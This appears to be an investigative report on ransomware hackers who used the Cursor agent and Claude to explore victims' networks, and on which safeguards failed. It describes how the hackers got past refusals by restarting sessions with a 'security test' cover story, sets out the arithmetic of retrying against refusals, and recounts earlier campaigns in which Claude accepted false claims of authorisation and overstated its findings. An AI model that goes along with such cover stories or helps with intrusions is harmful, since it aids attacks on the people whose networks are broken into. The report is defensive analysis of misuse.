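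Neither study examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 or a hacker's false claim of permission. The Anthropic experiments also used questions with short answers, whereas the Cursor agent was working through long technical tasks. A model may rely on its written reasoning to keep track of the many steps in a complicated task, and the text is then likely to reflect how it did the work. Deciding whether to take on the task is a much shorter step, which a model could complete without writing anything down. The sentence about legality is therefore harder to trust than, for example, a plan for mapping a network.

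The quoted sentence is therefore good evidence that the agent used the claim in its reasoning, but weak evidence that the claim decided the outcome. The agent probably needed no cover story for the routine tasks, but the claim may have led it to accept borderline requests it would otherwise have refused. Gambit's description of the story "overriding" the safeguards is plausible for those borderline requests, but the published evidence doesn't show that it applies to all of the hundreds of operations.

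The sentence is hard to interpret without the text around it. Reuters attributes it to one of the logs and doesn't say how often similar reasoning appeared in the others, what the hackers had just asked for, or whether the agent had refused the same request before. If the agent considered the test claim and rejected it in the sessions where it refused, it was capable of doubting the story, and its later acceptance would need explaining. If the claim never appeared in its reasoning in those sessions, Gambit's reading would look stronger.

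Gambit could answer some of these questions by publishing how many of the 28 sessions included the claim, and how many requests the agent refused with and without it. This wouldn't require naming any victims or explaining how to get around a refusal. The counts would still leave some doubt about whether the claim affected the agent's decisions, because the hackers may have used it only for requests they expected the agent to refuse.

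## What the agent did in the networks and how much it helped

The agent joined each attack partway through, when the hackers gave it a stolen login or a connection they had already opened. It then explored the victim's network and tried to gain wider access. People ran the ransomware at the end. Gambit's Eyal Sela estimated that the agent made the hackers 30 to 50 per cent faster, but nobody has measured the effect, and most of the agent's commands failed at the first attempt.

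### What the hackers supplied and what the agent did

The agent's first job was often to connect to the victim's network. According to Coker, the hackers told it to install and set up VPN software, then log in with details they supplied. In other cases they had already opened a route into the network, and the agent only had to send its traffic through that route.

After the agent got into the network of the Argentine pharmaceutical distributor, it wrote "Great! VPN connected successfully!", according to the Reuters story in Ynetnews. Reuters describes this as the agent breaching the company, and the agent did make the connection. But if the hackers had supplied the login, they had already done the part that a stranger would find hardest.

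Once connected, the agent did reconnaissance, including checking what the stolen account was allowed to do. Markovic reports that in the attacks Sophos investigated, the agents also searched shared folders, documents and backups for passwords. Employees leave passwords in many places, such as spreadsheets and old setup instructions. A simple search for the word "password" misses many of them, and reading thousands of files by hand takes days. A language model can read the files quickly and recognise a login from the sentence around it, so an agent could plausibly save a lot of time on this task.

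The agent then tried to gain further access by taking over more powerful accounts or moving to other machines. Some of these attempts involved passwords that the victims' systems had stored as hashes, a scrambled form that an attacker has to decode before using the passwords. "Let's try to crack these hashes," the agent wrote in one session that Reuters read.

The hackers also used Cursor to plan attacks. CloudSEK found that the affiliate had it draft and reason through sequences of attack steps, including one complete plan in Russian for taking over accounts. Coker reports that in some orders, the hackers told the agent to follow an attack plan generated earlier. If these were the same plans, the agent both proposed the attack steps and carried them out, with a person deciding in between whether to go ahead.

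The hackers still ran the ransomware themselves. CloudSEK describes the encryptor as deployed "under the operator's own hand", which agrees with what Sophos found in its own files. Neither company explains why. One likely reason is that a victim is certain to notice encryption. If an agent had started the encryptor before the hackers finished copying the victim's data, they would have lost much of their power to threaten a leak. An agent would also have saved them little effort, since the encryptor was a finished program with settings for which files to encrypt and how much of each one.

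The agent's earlier work still helped prepare for the encryption. For example, one operator requested a list of backup and storage systems, which a person could have used to decide where to run the ransomware.

### How closely the hackers directed it

Sometimes the hackers gave the agent only an objective, such as finding out what rights a user had. *Hackers Used AI Assistant Cursor for Attacks on Corporate Networks* describes these orders as leaving the agent completely free to choose its approach. At other times, the hackers told it which tool to use or gave it a plan to follow.

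When a command failed, the agent sometimes adjusted it without being asked, and sometimes suggested other approaches suited to the particular network. It could present these as a numbered list for the hackers to pick from. Choosing from a list takes less knowledge than writing one, but choosing well still requires some idea of what each option would do and whether the victim might notice it.

The hackers also gave the agent standing orders to avoid noisy or disruptive actions, which limited its freedom even when they let it choose the method. The orders show that somebody on the hackers' side knew which actions were likely to attract attention, either from experience or because an earlier attack had gone wrong.

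In Sophos's files, the operator ordered the agent not to guess administrators' passwords "anymore". The word implies that the agent had already been doing so, and that the operator had looked at its work, disliked the method and stepped in. The operator was evidently supervising the agent without having approved every detail in advance.

Sophos and Gambit give somewhat different impressions of how much the agents did by themselves. Markovic, summarising Sophos, writes that the agents moved between machines "with little input" from the people directing them, and describes the attacks in Gambit's report as semi-automated. The hackers may have become more willing to leave the agents alone after the spring sessions, or the newer models they added may have needed less help. Sophos and Gambit may also have described similar behaviour in different words, since a hacker who types one short order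 and waits for twenty commands to run gives little input but still chooses each task.

CloudSEK's evidence suggests that the affiliate was fairly closely involved in at least one attack. In the sessions it recovered, CloudSEK found unusually long exchanges between the affiliate and Cursor. These suggest that the affiliate kept reading the results and giving new orders, but they could also mean that the agent kept getting stuck.

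The average number of commands the agent ran per message from the hackers would be a better measure. Two commands per message would mean the hackers were steering almost constantly, while fifty would mean they mostly set goals. Gambit had the data to work this out, but neither Coker nor Reuters gives the figure. They also don't say whether the hackers set Cursor to run commands automatically or approved each one, which would have greatly affected how long the hackers had to spend at the keyboard.

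Aurora's use of the agent was less automated than the attacks on online retailers that Sela described in September, in which AI agents ran almost the whole operation unattended. In the Cursor sessions, people gained access to the networks, chose the objectives and decided when to use the ransomware.

### Failed commands and confident messages

Most of the agent's commands failed on the first attempt, according to the Gambit researchers Coker quotes. The agent or the hackers then revised the commands and scripts, often several times. Some eventually worked, but others never did, and for those the hackers got only a report of what the agent had tried.

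Whole tasks can succeed much more often than individual commands, because the agent can try again when a command fails. If each attempt had an independent one-in-three chance of working, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration, and real attempts are rarely independent. If a command fails because of a typing error, fixing the error solves the problem, but rewriting the command won't help if the stolen account lacks the necessary permission.

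Retrying also takes an attacker much less effort when the agent does it. A person who has to read an error message, look up its meaning and rewrite a script may give up after a few tries, whereas the agent could keep going while the hacker did something else. But failed logins and rejected requests can leave records on the victim's machines, so an agent that needs many attempts may give security staff more chances to notice the attack.

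It's hard to tell how much of the failure was the agent's fault. Experienced penetration testers also run many commands that don't work, because the systems are unfamiliar and some are properly secured. Gambit's finding doesn't include a human success rate for comparison. The hackers' own equipment also caused problems. CloudSEK records one attempt to gain wider access that failed because of a fault in the affiliate's network setup, although it doesn't say whether the agent was involved.

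The agent's messages were more optimistic than these results. When it found a vulnerable machine in Teckentrup's network, it recommended a well-known malicious tool and rated the chance of success "VERY HIGH". Given how many commands failed, a hacker would have been unwise to trust such a rating without question. But this attack may have had a better chance than most, since the agent had already found a weakness and the tool was well established. Reuters doesn't report whether the attack worked.

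When the agent celebrated the VPN connection, it was reporting something that had already happened and that the hackers could easily check. Connecting was also one of the simpler tasks. The agent promised nothing in its suggestion about scrambled passwords. So only the Teckentrup message was a forecast, and one forecast can't show whether the agent was generally overconfident.

Someone with access to the logs of all 28 sessions could compare every prediction the agent made with the result. If the attacks it rated as very likely to succeed did so nine times out of ten, the ratings would have helped the hackers decide what to try first, but if it gave high ratings to nearly everything, they were useless. The agent's cheerful style isn't evidence either way, since chatbots often write like that even about minor tasks such as correcting spelling.

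### The estimate of time saved

Sela told Reuters that the agent "probably" made the hackers "30, 40, 50 percent faster" by letting them skip manual work. This is the only published figure for how much the agent helped in the spring attacks, and it can be read in two ways.

Being 50 per cent faster usually means working at one and a half times the original speed, so a ten-hour job would take about 6.7 hours. But people also use the phrase to mean that a job takes 50 per cent less time. The same job would then take five hours, and the hackers would be working at twice their original speed.

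| Meaning of "faster" for a ten-hour job | 30 per cent | 40 per cent | 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hackers work at 1.3 to 1.5 times the speed | 7.7 hours | 7.1 hours | 6.7 hours |
| The hackers save 30 to 50 per cent of the time | 7 hours | 6 hours | 5 hours |

The two meanings differ by less than an hour at the lower end and by more than an hour and a half at the upper end. Sela's explanation, that the agent let the hackers skip manual work, may fit the second meaning slightly better. But Sela was speaking to a reporter, and the range from 30 to 50 and the word "probably" suggest a rough impression, so the remark probably shouldn't be read that closely.

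It also isn't clear which work the estimate covers. The agent didn't speed up the victims' decisions about whether to pay, for example. Suppose that an attack took the hackers ten hours of work and that the agent helped with half of it. If the agent made those five hours go 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast, they would take between 3.8 and 3.3 hours. The whole attack would then take about 8.8 to 8.3 hours, which is only 13 to 20 per cent faster. If Sela meant the whole attack, the agent must have sped up its own part by considerably more than 50 per cent.

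The agent could also save a hacker labour without finishing a task sooner. If it took three hours over a task the hacker could have done in two, but the hacker spent those three hours attacking another company, the agent would still have increased what one person could do. This would matter a good deal to an affiliate with more than twenty victims. But a hacker who had to sit and answer the agent's questions couldn't use the time this way.

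The time between the first login and the encryption of files may matter most to the victims, because their security staff can still stop the attack during that period. Markovic quotes Sophos's advice that familiar defences, such as updating internet-facing equipment and using stronger login checks, still work against AI-assisted attackers, but that success depends on responding quickly. Even the smaller of the two speed-ups would give a company less time to react if it shortened this period and not just the hours the hackers worked.

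Sela is an expert who had read the sessions, so the estimate is better than an outsider's guess. But nobody compared how the same hackers attacked similar networks with and without the agent. The logs show what the agent did, but a reader has to estimate how long a person would have taken. It's also easy to notice the tasks the agent finished in seconds and overlook the time its user spent correcting it.

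Software engineers have made this mistake about their own work. In July 2025 the nonprofit research group METR reported an experiment with experienced programmers working on large, established software projects (summarised in Fortune, 2025). The programmers took 19 per cent longer to finish their tasks when they used AI tools such as Cursor and Claude, yet they believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster.

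METR's figure shouldn't be applied directly to the hackers. The programmers used tools from early 2025, before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and coding agents have improved a great deal since then. They were also working on projects they knew well, where an assistant is less useful. The hackers were exploring networks they had never seen before, and much of the work was routine searching that an agent does quickly, so the agent probably did save them time. METR's result is still a reason to distrust the size of any estimate based on impressions, even an expert's.

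Data on the affiliate's server may allow a better estimate of how much the agent helped. CloudSEK says the record of the affiliate's activity was timestamped, so an investigator could compare how long the affiliate took, with and without the agent, to get from first access to control of a network. The comparison could still understate how much the agent sped up the work, because the affiliate may have used it mainly on networks that proved difficult.

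### Whether the agent changed the outcome

Even if the agent saved the hackers time, they might have taken over the same networks without it. Reuters could not establish how far the agent had facilitated the break-ins, or whether each one had led to data theft and an extortion attempt. According to the it-daily article, Gambit emphasises that nobody can determine the agent's role in each breach with certainty.

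The logs show what the agent did, but an investigator can't tell how much it helped without knowing what the hackers would have done on their own. If the agent spent an hour finding a useful password, the hackers might otherwise have found it themselves in three hours, found another way in, or moved on to an easier victim. The company would have avoided the attack only in the last case.

Bayou Title appears both in the chat data and on the leak site, so it is reasonable to believe that the hackers used the agent against the company and later tried to extort it. But this doesn't show whether the agent found anything important.

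Sophos has the strongest evidence that an agent's work led to serious consequences. In some networks, the agents gained control of the victim's domain, the main step that makes a large ransomware attack possible, and three of those victims later appeared on Aurora's leak site. But people gave the agents their initial access, and the hackers might have gained control of the domains without agents, as ransomware groups often did before AI agents existed.

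Sophos's later account is therefore more worrying than Gambit's description of failed commands and repeated corrections. Both accounts can be true, because an agent can fail at most of what it tries and still take over a network if one attempt works. But Sophos's findings mean that the failures in the spring sessions are a poor guide to what Aurora's members could do with agents by the autumn.

### Whether the agent replaced skill or added speed

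AI agents could let people with little training carry out attacks that used to require experts, which would increase the number of capable attackers. They could also help experts do familiar work faster, so each could carry out more attacks. Sophos concludes that AI can both speed up parts of an attack and "reduce the level of technical aptitude needed".

Parts of the Cursor sessions support the idea that less skilled people could benefit from the agent. It could turn a goal stated in ordinary language into working commands, interpret the errors and offer options for the next step. Beginners normally get stuck at these points. The hackers' simplest orders, such as "Find any working passwords", required no technical vocabulary.

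The hackers' short orders show that the agent could work from brief instructions, but they show very little about what the hackers knew. An expert in a hurry would type the same thing, just as a senior engineer often gives a junior colleague a short instruction because both know what it involves.

Other evidence suggests that the affiliate knew quite a lot about hacking. CloudSEK found that the affiliate followed the same steps against one victim after another and named the resulting files the same way each time. The affiliate kept a private collection of custom tools, with documentation in Russian, and had rebuilt one public attack toolkit as an independent program. The detailed orders to the agent, and the list of things it must not do, also look like the work of someone who had done this before.

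None of this quite proves the affiliate was an expert. Most of the attack code was copied from public sources, which takes less skill than writing it. AI may also have helped make the custom tools, given the early tool-building that Sophos described. Sophos has high confidence that the group used AI to check whether its tools could get past victims' security software. A private collection of programs used to be good evidence of its owner's ability, but it is weaker evidence now that a coding agent could have written some of them.

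The affiliate's routine is harder to explain away because it reflects choices repeated across many networks. The public record also suggests that Aurora's members can manage without an agent. In an intrusion that the security company Black Hills Information Security documented in August, the attackers posed as IT support staff to get in, gained administrator accounts, stole data and ran the encryptor. The Hacker News doesn't mention AI in its summary of that attack. The attackers may still have used AI, but ransomware groups already knew how to do every step.

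Criminals also need to turn their access to a network into money. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, contrasts established extortion groups with two people who used AI in earlier attacks. One breached nine Mexican government agencies within weeks, and the other, in Ethiopia, hacked at least 14 companies. Both were very successful at hacking but struggled to make money from it. AI had perhaps made up for a lack of technical skill or labour, but not for the lack of other things a criminal business needs.

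The Aurora affiliate already had that business through the group and so never needed to master every part of an attack. An agent that handles the work inside the network could remove one of the largest skills an affiliate still needs. This is a practical concern because Sophos found that the group gave similar AI technology to its associates, so a newcomer might receive both the agent and instructions from someone more experienced.

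The evidence from the spring sessions fits the second form of benefit better. The hackers had access before the agent started, appear to have had their own method, and corrected the agent when they disliked its approach. The agent probably saved them labour, and it may have helped with particular techniques they knew less well, such as the one for which CloudSEK found a specially drafted plan. There is no sign that a beginner used the agent, so we can't tell from these sessions how one would have done with it. A beginner who couldn't tell a promising suggestion from a bad one might have failed more often, or might have succeeded anyway by letting the agent keep trying.

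## Which safeguards failed and which cannot be judged

The hackers carried out hundreds of malicious operations with a commercial product whose makers forbid hacking. Several safeguards could have prevented this. The chat logs show fairly well how the safeguards inside a conversation performed, but they contain almost nothing about what Cursor and Anthropic could see from outside.

In this table, a safeguard counts as having failed if its purpose was to prevent such use and the hackers got past it.

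| Safeguard | Who could provide it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Anthropic | Shown to have failed |
| Memory of refusals across sessions | Cursor or Anthropic | Shown to have failed, if it existed |
| Controls on the commands the agent could run | Cursor | Probably failed |
| Monitoring of accounts | Cursor | Unknown |
| Monitoring of requests to the model | Anthropic | Unknown |
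| Limits by country | Cursor and Anthropic | Unknown |
| Terms of use | Cursor and Anthropic | Shown to have failed as a deterrent |

### Refusals that lasted only one session

The model's trained refusals are the clearest failure. Gambit's Eyal Sela told Reuters, in a story that Claims Journal carried, that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a request, the hacker almost always got past the refusal by starting a new conversation and stressing that the attack was a test.

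The requests that the model first refused and then granted are stronger evidence of failure, because its refusals were correct. Routine requests that it granted straight away, such as listing a user's rights, are weaker evidence.

Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, told Reuters that AI companies face a "cat-and-mouse game" with users who try to get around their safeguards. The Aurora hackers needed few of the new tricks that phrase suggests. They used a familiar cover story and started new chats, as every Cursor user does.

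The model may have no record of an earlier refusal, so each new session gives the user another chance. Suppose a model refuses a certain harmful request four times in five, and each session is independent of the others. The chance that it refuses in five sessions in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so someone who tries five times will probably get the model to comply at least once. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published how often Sonnet 4.5 refused the hackers' requests.

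With better training, a user would need more attempts to get help from the agent, but that wouldn't necessarily stop a patient user. If the agent refused 95 per cent of the time, a user would need 14 attempts for a better than even chance of success. At 99 per cent, it would take 69, which is tedious but might not deter someone who expects a large ransom.

Real refusals aren't independent of one another, so getting past them can be harder or easier than the calculation suggests. A model might always refuse four kinds of request and always grant a fifth. Its average refusal rate across the five would still be 80 per cent, but repeating a refused request would never work. But a user who learns from each refusal and changes the wording may need fewer attempts than calculated. Since the hackers almost always got through in the end, few of the refusals they met can have been firm.

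A safeguard that works across sessions has to keep its records outside the conversation. For example, Cursor could count how often models refused an account's requests to break into networks, and have an employee review the account after a certain number of refusals. Such safeguards would sometimes flag honest users. Programmers frequently restart chats, often just because a long conversation has become muddled, and penetration testers are bound to run into refusals.

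An alarm that simply counted refusals might not have caught these hackers. They met only a handful of refusals in more than six weeks, which may be fewer than some lawful testers meet. The alarm would have needed to track what followed each refusal, such as a new session with the same request and the same unsupported story.

Anthropic would also have lost track of a user who took a refused request to another company's model. Only Cursor could have noticed that one model refused a request and another accepted it.

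Neither company has said whether it kept any such record in the spring. If one did, it didn't stop the hackers from starting again.

### Cursor's controls on commands

Cursor's approval prompts and sandbox were a poor defence against hackers who wanted the commands to run.

Under the September 2026 version of Cursor's *Terms of Service*, a customer who lets the agent run code without review accepts the risk of outages, lost data and security weaknesses, and must ensure that suitable safeguards and monitoring are in place. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, found that the version in force during the attacks also put the risk of unreviewed code on the user. This makes sense when programmers might damage their own projects, but in this case it left the attackers responsible for the agent's safety.

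Cursor may also have had filters that looked for attack commands, but no published account mentions any. Coker reports that the agent scanned victims' networks and tried well-known methods of gaining higher privileges, so if there was a filter, it let many attack commands through. Most commands failed at the first attempt, and an outside reader can't tell whether a filter or Cursor's sandbox caused any of those failures. The agent did connect to victims' networks, so either the sandbox was off or the hackers had allowed outside connections.

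A filter would also have had trouble telling a crime from a lawful security test. For this reason, and because nobody has published the hackers' settings, it is fairer to say that the safeguard probably failed than that it has been shown to have failed. If Cursor never intended its command controls to protect outsiders, the weakness was a gap in the product's design, and the controls may have worked as planned.

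### Whether Cursor was watching

Cursor's current terms allow it to use customers' prompts and the agent's output to watch for abuse, enforce its rules and keep the service safe. It can also suspend an account without notice, and the terms list preventing abuse as a case where advance warning may not be possible.

This wording dates from after the attacks. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that Cursor rewrote its terms on 13 August, removing 52 sentences, adding 4 and changing 38. The main change it describes is that customers must now take disputes to court in Texas instead of to arbitration, which is unrelated to hacking. The terms that applied in the spring had taken effect on 13 January and already let Cursor suspend service without notice. It is less certain that they let Cursor use prompts for enforcement in the same way.

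Cursor's privacy policy also has a clause about using data to prevent fraud and abuse. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* shows similar clauses on 273 of the 343 platforms it tracks (about 80 per cent). Because such clauses are so common, Cursor's is weak evidence that anyone at the company was looking for hackers.

The chat logs cover more than six weeks, but they don't prove that Cursor never noticed the hackers. The logs come from the hackers' own server, so they can include what the hackers typed and what the agent replied. They wouldn't contain an internal alert at Cursor or an employee's notes on a suspicious account.

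The logs are good evidence that Cursor didn't keep the hackers off its service during those weeks, but not of what Cursor knew. The simplest explanation is that nobody there spotted the hackers in time. However, Cursor might have noticed them and left the account open while it gathered evidence, perhaps because the police had asked it to. The published reports don't say how many accounts the hackers used, so Cursor might also have closed one and seen them return with another. Or an alert might have sat in a queue behind thousands of others. There is no direct evidence for any of these alternatives.

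The end of the logs in late May doesn't mean that Cursor finally acted, because the hackers could have switched to a different computer or finished the work they wanted help with. The records that Sophos recovered in August make a permanent ban seem unlikely, although Sophos hasn't published when the group used each model.

### Whether Anthropic was watching

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 with extra protections that it calls AI Safety Level 3. They include classifiers, which are programs that check what users send to a model and what it writes back, and can block dangerous material. Anthropic aimed them mainly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They weren't designed to react to a search for passwords in a garage door manufacturer's network, so the Cursor case isn't evidence that they work badly.

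Anthropic could also have looked for hacking by scanning conversations afterwards and passing suspicious ones to its staff. Cursor's privacy mode may have made that harder, because model makers agree not to store the code of customers who switch it on. Neither Reuters nor Gambit reports whether the hackers used this mode.

The best sign that Anthropic was told something comes from Sophos. Help Net Security reported on 2 June that a ransomware group had used Cursor and Claude Opus 4.5, another of Anthropic's models, to build a lab for testing malware against security products. Rafe Pilling of Sophos said his company had been in touch with Anthropic about its observations. Sophos wouldn't name the group because it was still investigating.

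The group may well have been Aurora. Markovic reports that Sophos is now highly confident that Aurora used AI for this kind of testing. The people behind the laboratory also wrote many of their scripts in Russian and presented the project to Claude as red team work. These similarities make the connection likely, but Sophos didn't make it in June, and other Russian-speaking criminals could have done the same things.

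If it was Aurora, Anthropic had outside information about the group no later than 2 June, twelve days after the last chat in the Reuters account. Pilling didn't say when Sophos first got in touch. A warning in April would have reached Anthropic while the hackers were inside victims' networks, but one on 1 June would have come too late to affect the sessions that Reuters read. The warning was also about the laboratory, so it may not have helped Anthropic find the people using Cursor against a Belgian chemical company.

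Anthropic may have known about the hackers without Sophos's help, or it may have received the warning but been unable to trace them through Cursor. Sophos later found that the attackers had added other companies' models, and linked the change to their move from building tools to carrying out break-ins. It still listed Anthropic's models among those used in the attacks, so the change does not show that Anthropic had shut them out.

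### Country limits

An August 2026 version of Cursor's *Acceptable Use Policy* forbids customers from operating in regions where Cursor doesn't offer its service. Model makers also decide where customers may use their models. Anthropic has not offered Claude in Russia, although it has in some other CIS countries, including Kazakhstan.

The hackers spoke Russian, but that doesn't show which country they were in or which of these rules applied. The limit on Claude failed if they were in Russia, but did not apply if they were in Kazakhstan or Germany.

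The technical evidence reveals little about what location Cursor saw. CloudSEK found that every action against a victim passed through a rented server, usually in Germany or the United States. This hid the hackers' location from their victims, but not necessarily from Cursor. Since the chat logs were on a Linux server, the hackers may have run Cursor there, in which case Cursor would have seen a hosting company's IP address. That wouldn't have looked very strange, because many programmers work on rented machines.

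Cursor might have had other clues. Its terms allow it to ask for a customer's name and contact details, and paying customers normally leave a billing record with Stripe, its payment processor. But criminals can use false names and other people's cards, and neither Reuters nor CloudSEK reports how the hackers paid. Investigators would need the account records to tell whether the country limits failed.

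### What the terms of use could do

The hackers broke Cursor's rules under any plausible reading, and those rules were in place well before Aurora began breaking into companies' networks. Cursor's trial terms from April 2026 banned any illegal use, and the same clause appeared in a July 2025 copy of its *Master Services Agreement*, the contract for business customers. Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, traced Cursor's list of use restrictions to a 19 June 2025 update.

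The August 2026 version of the acceptable use policy is more explicit. It bans hacking by name and attempts to get around protective measures. It also requires customers to follow the policy of the company that made the model they use. These rules may have been in force in the spring, but the August copy doesn't prove it.

The policy allows customers to circumvent safeguards only with Cursor's "official written consent", so an honest penetration tester who kept getting refusals could have asked Cursor for it. Getting past a refusal by starting again and insisting that the work was a test could breach the policy even if the tester had the network owner's permission, because the owner can't waive Cursor's rules.

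Anthropic's consumer terms also forbid unlawful use and make account holders responsible for everything done through their accounts. An archived British version of the terms bans using Anthropic's services to gain unauthorised access. People accept those terms when they sign up directly with Anthropic, but the hackers used Claude through Cursor. Anthropic's rules would have applied to them mainly through whatever terms Cursor made its customers accept.

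Terms of use can discourage customers who have something to lose, and they give a company clear grounds to close an account, but they don't stop anyone from typing a request. People prepared to commit computer crime and extortion were unlikely to be deterred by a software contract. Cursor also requires customers to report unauthorised use that they notice, but this helps little when the customer is the offender and the victim doesn't know that Cursor is involved.

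Stricter terms can also hinder honest users. Muir, Burnat and Joinson (2026) compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They found large differences in how strict and specific the restrictions were, and particular complications for security researchers. These differences matter for a product like Cursor, where switching models within the editor can also change which company's rules apply. This may confuse lawful testers, while criminals can ignore the rules and look for the model that refuses least.

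### Who could see the hackers and who could stop them

When a Cursor customer picks Claude, Cursor sends the customer's request and its own standing instructions to Anthropic's model. Both companies therefore handle the request, but they know different things about the person who wrote it.

| | Cursor | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the hackers' requests | Requests to every model in Cursor | Requests to Claude |
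| Knowledge of the customer | Account and billing details, which may be false | Probably little beyond what Cursor passed on |
| Power to close the Cursor account | Yes | No, but it could ask Cursor to do so |
| Power to change what Claude refuses | Limited to its own instructions and filters | Yes |

Access here means only that the text passed through a company's systems. Employees may never have read it, and either company may have deleted it soon afterwards.

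This arrangement makes it easy for a persistent user to escape the notice of both companies. Anthropic may be better at recognising an attack from the requests, because it trained the model and sees how people misuse it in many products. But all of Cursor's customers reach Claude through Cursor, so unless Cursor attaches a customer identifier to each request, Anthropic may not be able to tell whether ten suspicious sessions came from one hacker or ten unrelated people. Cursor can tell which sessions belong to the same customer, but may not have a team that can recognise an attack on a company's user accounts.

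Anthropic could have pressured Cursor by threatening to withdraw its models, but withdrawing them over one criminal customer would have been drastic, since a very large number of honest programmers would have lost access to Claude. A more practical approach would be a contract that requires Cursor to investigate accounts Anthropic flags and to close them within a fixed time if it confirms the suspicion. The companies' contract isn't public, so there is no way to tell whether it already required this.

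OpenAI has revealed a little about its contract with Cursor. On 28 August, the day after the Reuters story appeared, it told SpaceX that it planned to stop supplying models to Cursor. According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), the company normally relies on custom contracts with large partners to make sure that they follow its terms and that the product "provides for safety at scale". A model maker can therefore negotiate safety with a toolmaker before any customer signs up.

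OpenAI didn't include the Aurora case in its stated reasons for the decision, though the timing might suggest a connection. It said it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It cited Twitter's conduct after Musk bought it, and Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's contract also gave it only a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners, which is enough to explain the date.

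OpenAI said it felt more accountable for how people used its next model, Astra, as AI became more capable. This general safety concern could cover hacking, but the model in the recovered sessions was Anthropic's, so the case gave OpenAI no specific evidence about how Cursor handled misuse of OpenAI's models.

The decision also shows that ending such a contract is too slow a way to stop an attack in progress, although the contract can push a toolmaker to build better safeguards. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the cutoff date, which gave developers the longest notice the contract allowed, but said it wouldn't supply new models in the meantime. Eleven weeks is a reasonable time for programmers to change their tools, but it is longer than the whole period covered by the spring chat logs.

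Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company planned to add computing power for Claude in Cursor. Anthropic evidently wasn't planning to leave Cursor over the Aurora case. It may still have asked for changes in private, and a model maker has more influence over a toolmaker if it stays.

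### The companies' silence

Cursor, SpaceX and Anthropic didn't answer Reuters' questions about the hacking. Benzinga's *SpaceX's Cursor AI Helped 'Russian-Speaking' Hackers Breach More Than 20 Companies* (2026) reported on 28 August that they hadn't immediately responded to its request either. As of early December, none of the three appears to have published an account of the case or announced that it had banned the hackers.

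*Incident 1661* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists Anysphere and Anthropic among the alleged developers of the system the hackers used. It collects reports from Reuters, Gambit and CloudSEK. The Reuters journalists and both security companies worked from evidence from the attackers' side, so they could not say what had shown up in Cursor's or Anthropic's own systems.

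The silence is hard to interpret. A company that missed the hackers would have an obvious reason not to discuss it, but one that caught them might also keep quiet to avoid revealing how it finds criminals, or because the police were still looking for them. Sophos cited active investigations when it withheld the ransomware group's name in June, and Cursor or Anthropic could have had the same reason in August.

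## Other attacks in which an AI was told the work was legitimate

Anthropic has not published an account of the Cursor case, but it has described two earlier campaigns in which attackers told Claude that their hacking was security work. Outside investigators have reconstructed two other such campaigns from the attackers' chat logs. The four attackers were an extortionist, a state espionage group, an unidentified hacker who collected Mexican identity records, and an inexperienced criminal using a stolen copy of Claude.

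### Two campaigns that Anthropic stopped

In the summer of 2025, a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data from organisations and demand money to keep it private. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) estimates that the campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies.

The criminal claimed to be testing network security under official support contracts. This claim was in a file of standing instructions sent with every request, whereas the Cursor hackers repeated theirs when they started a new chat. A provider that finds a fixed text like this once can search for it elsewhere.

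Claude Code looked for ways into networks, collected passwords and sorted the stolen files. It then used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone paid.

The cover story doesn't fit this work well, since a tester with a support contract wouldn't need a ransom note. Claude may have accepted the story early and not reconsidered it, or it may have paid the story little attention. Anthropic published only simulated examples of the instruction file and Claude's output, so readers can't tell from them how Claude reasoned about the contracts.

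Anthropic banned the accounts and began developing a classifier for this kind of activity. It doesn't explain how it first noticed the criminal.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic confirmed that they had broken into a handful of these. The attackers had claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive testing.

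Besides telling Claude a cover story, the attackers deceived it by using software that split the campaign into small technical tasks, each of which looked ordinary on its own. Claude therefore often had less evidence against the story than the Cursor agent did when it followed an attack through a company's network.

Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work by itself. People chose the targets, approved the step from exploring a system to breaking into it, and decided which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. If the shorter times in each example go together, and the longer times do too, the person supplied only about 3 to 5 per cent of the working time, so the estimate of 80 to 90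 per cent must measure something other than hours. Anthropic based it on the pace and volume of requests, but doesn't define a unit of tactical work.

Claude also exaggerated its results. It reported passwords that turned out not to work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its claims. This is much better evidence of unreliable reporting by an AI agent than the single optimistic forecast about Teckentrup in the Cursor logs.

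The cover story worked long enough for the attackers to start their campaign, but their sustained activity eventually led to their detection. Anthropic closed accounts over the next ten days as it identified them, and notified affected organisations. The group wanted intelligence, and Anthropic reports no demands for money.

### Two campaigns that came to light through the attackers' logs

A hacker writing in Spanish used Claude to attack Mexican government bodies for about a month, starting in December 2025. Lawfare counts nine agencies. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) names eight victims that Gambit identified, including the federal tax authority and the national electoral institute. The institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months, and the state government of Jalisco denied any breach of its systems.

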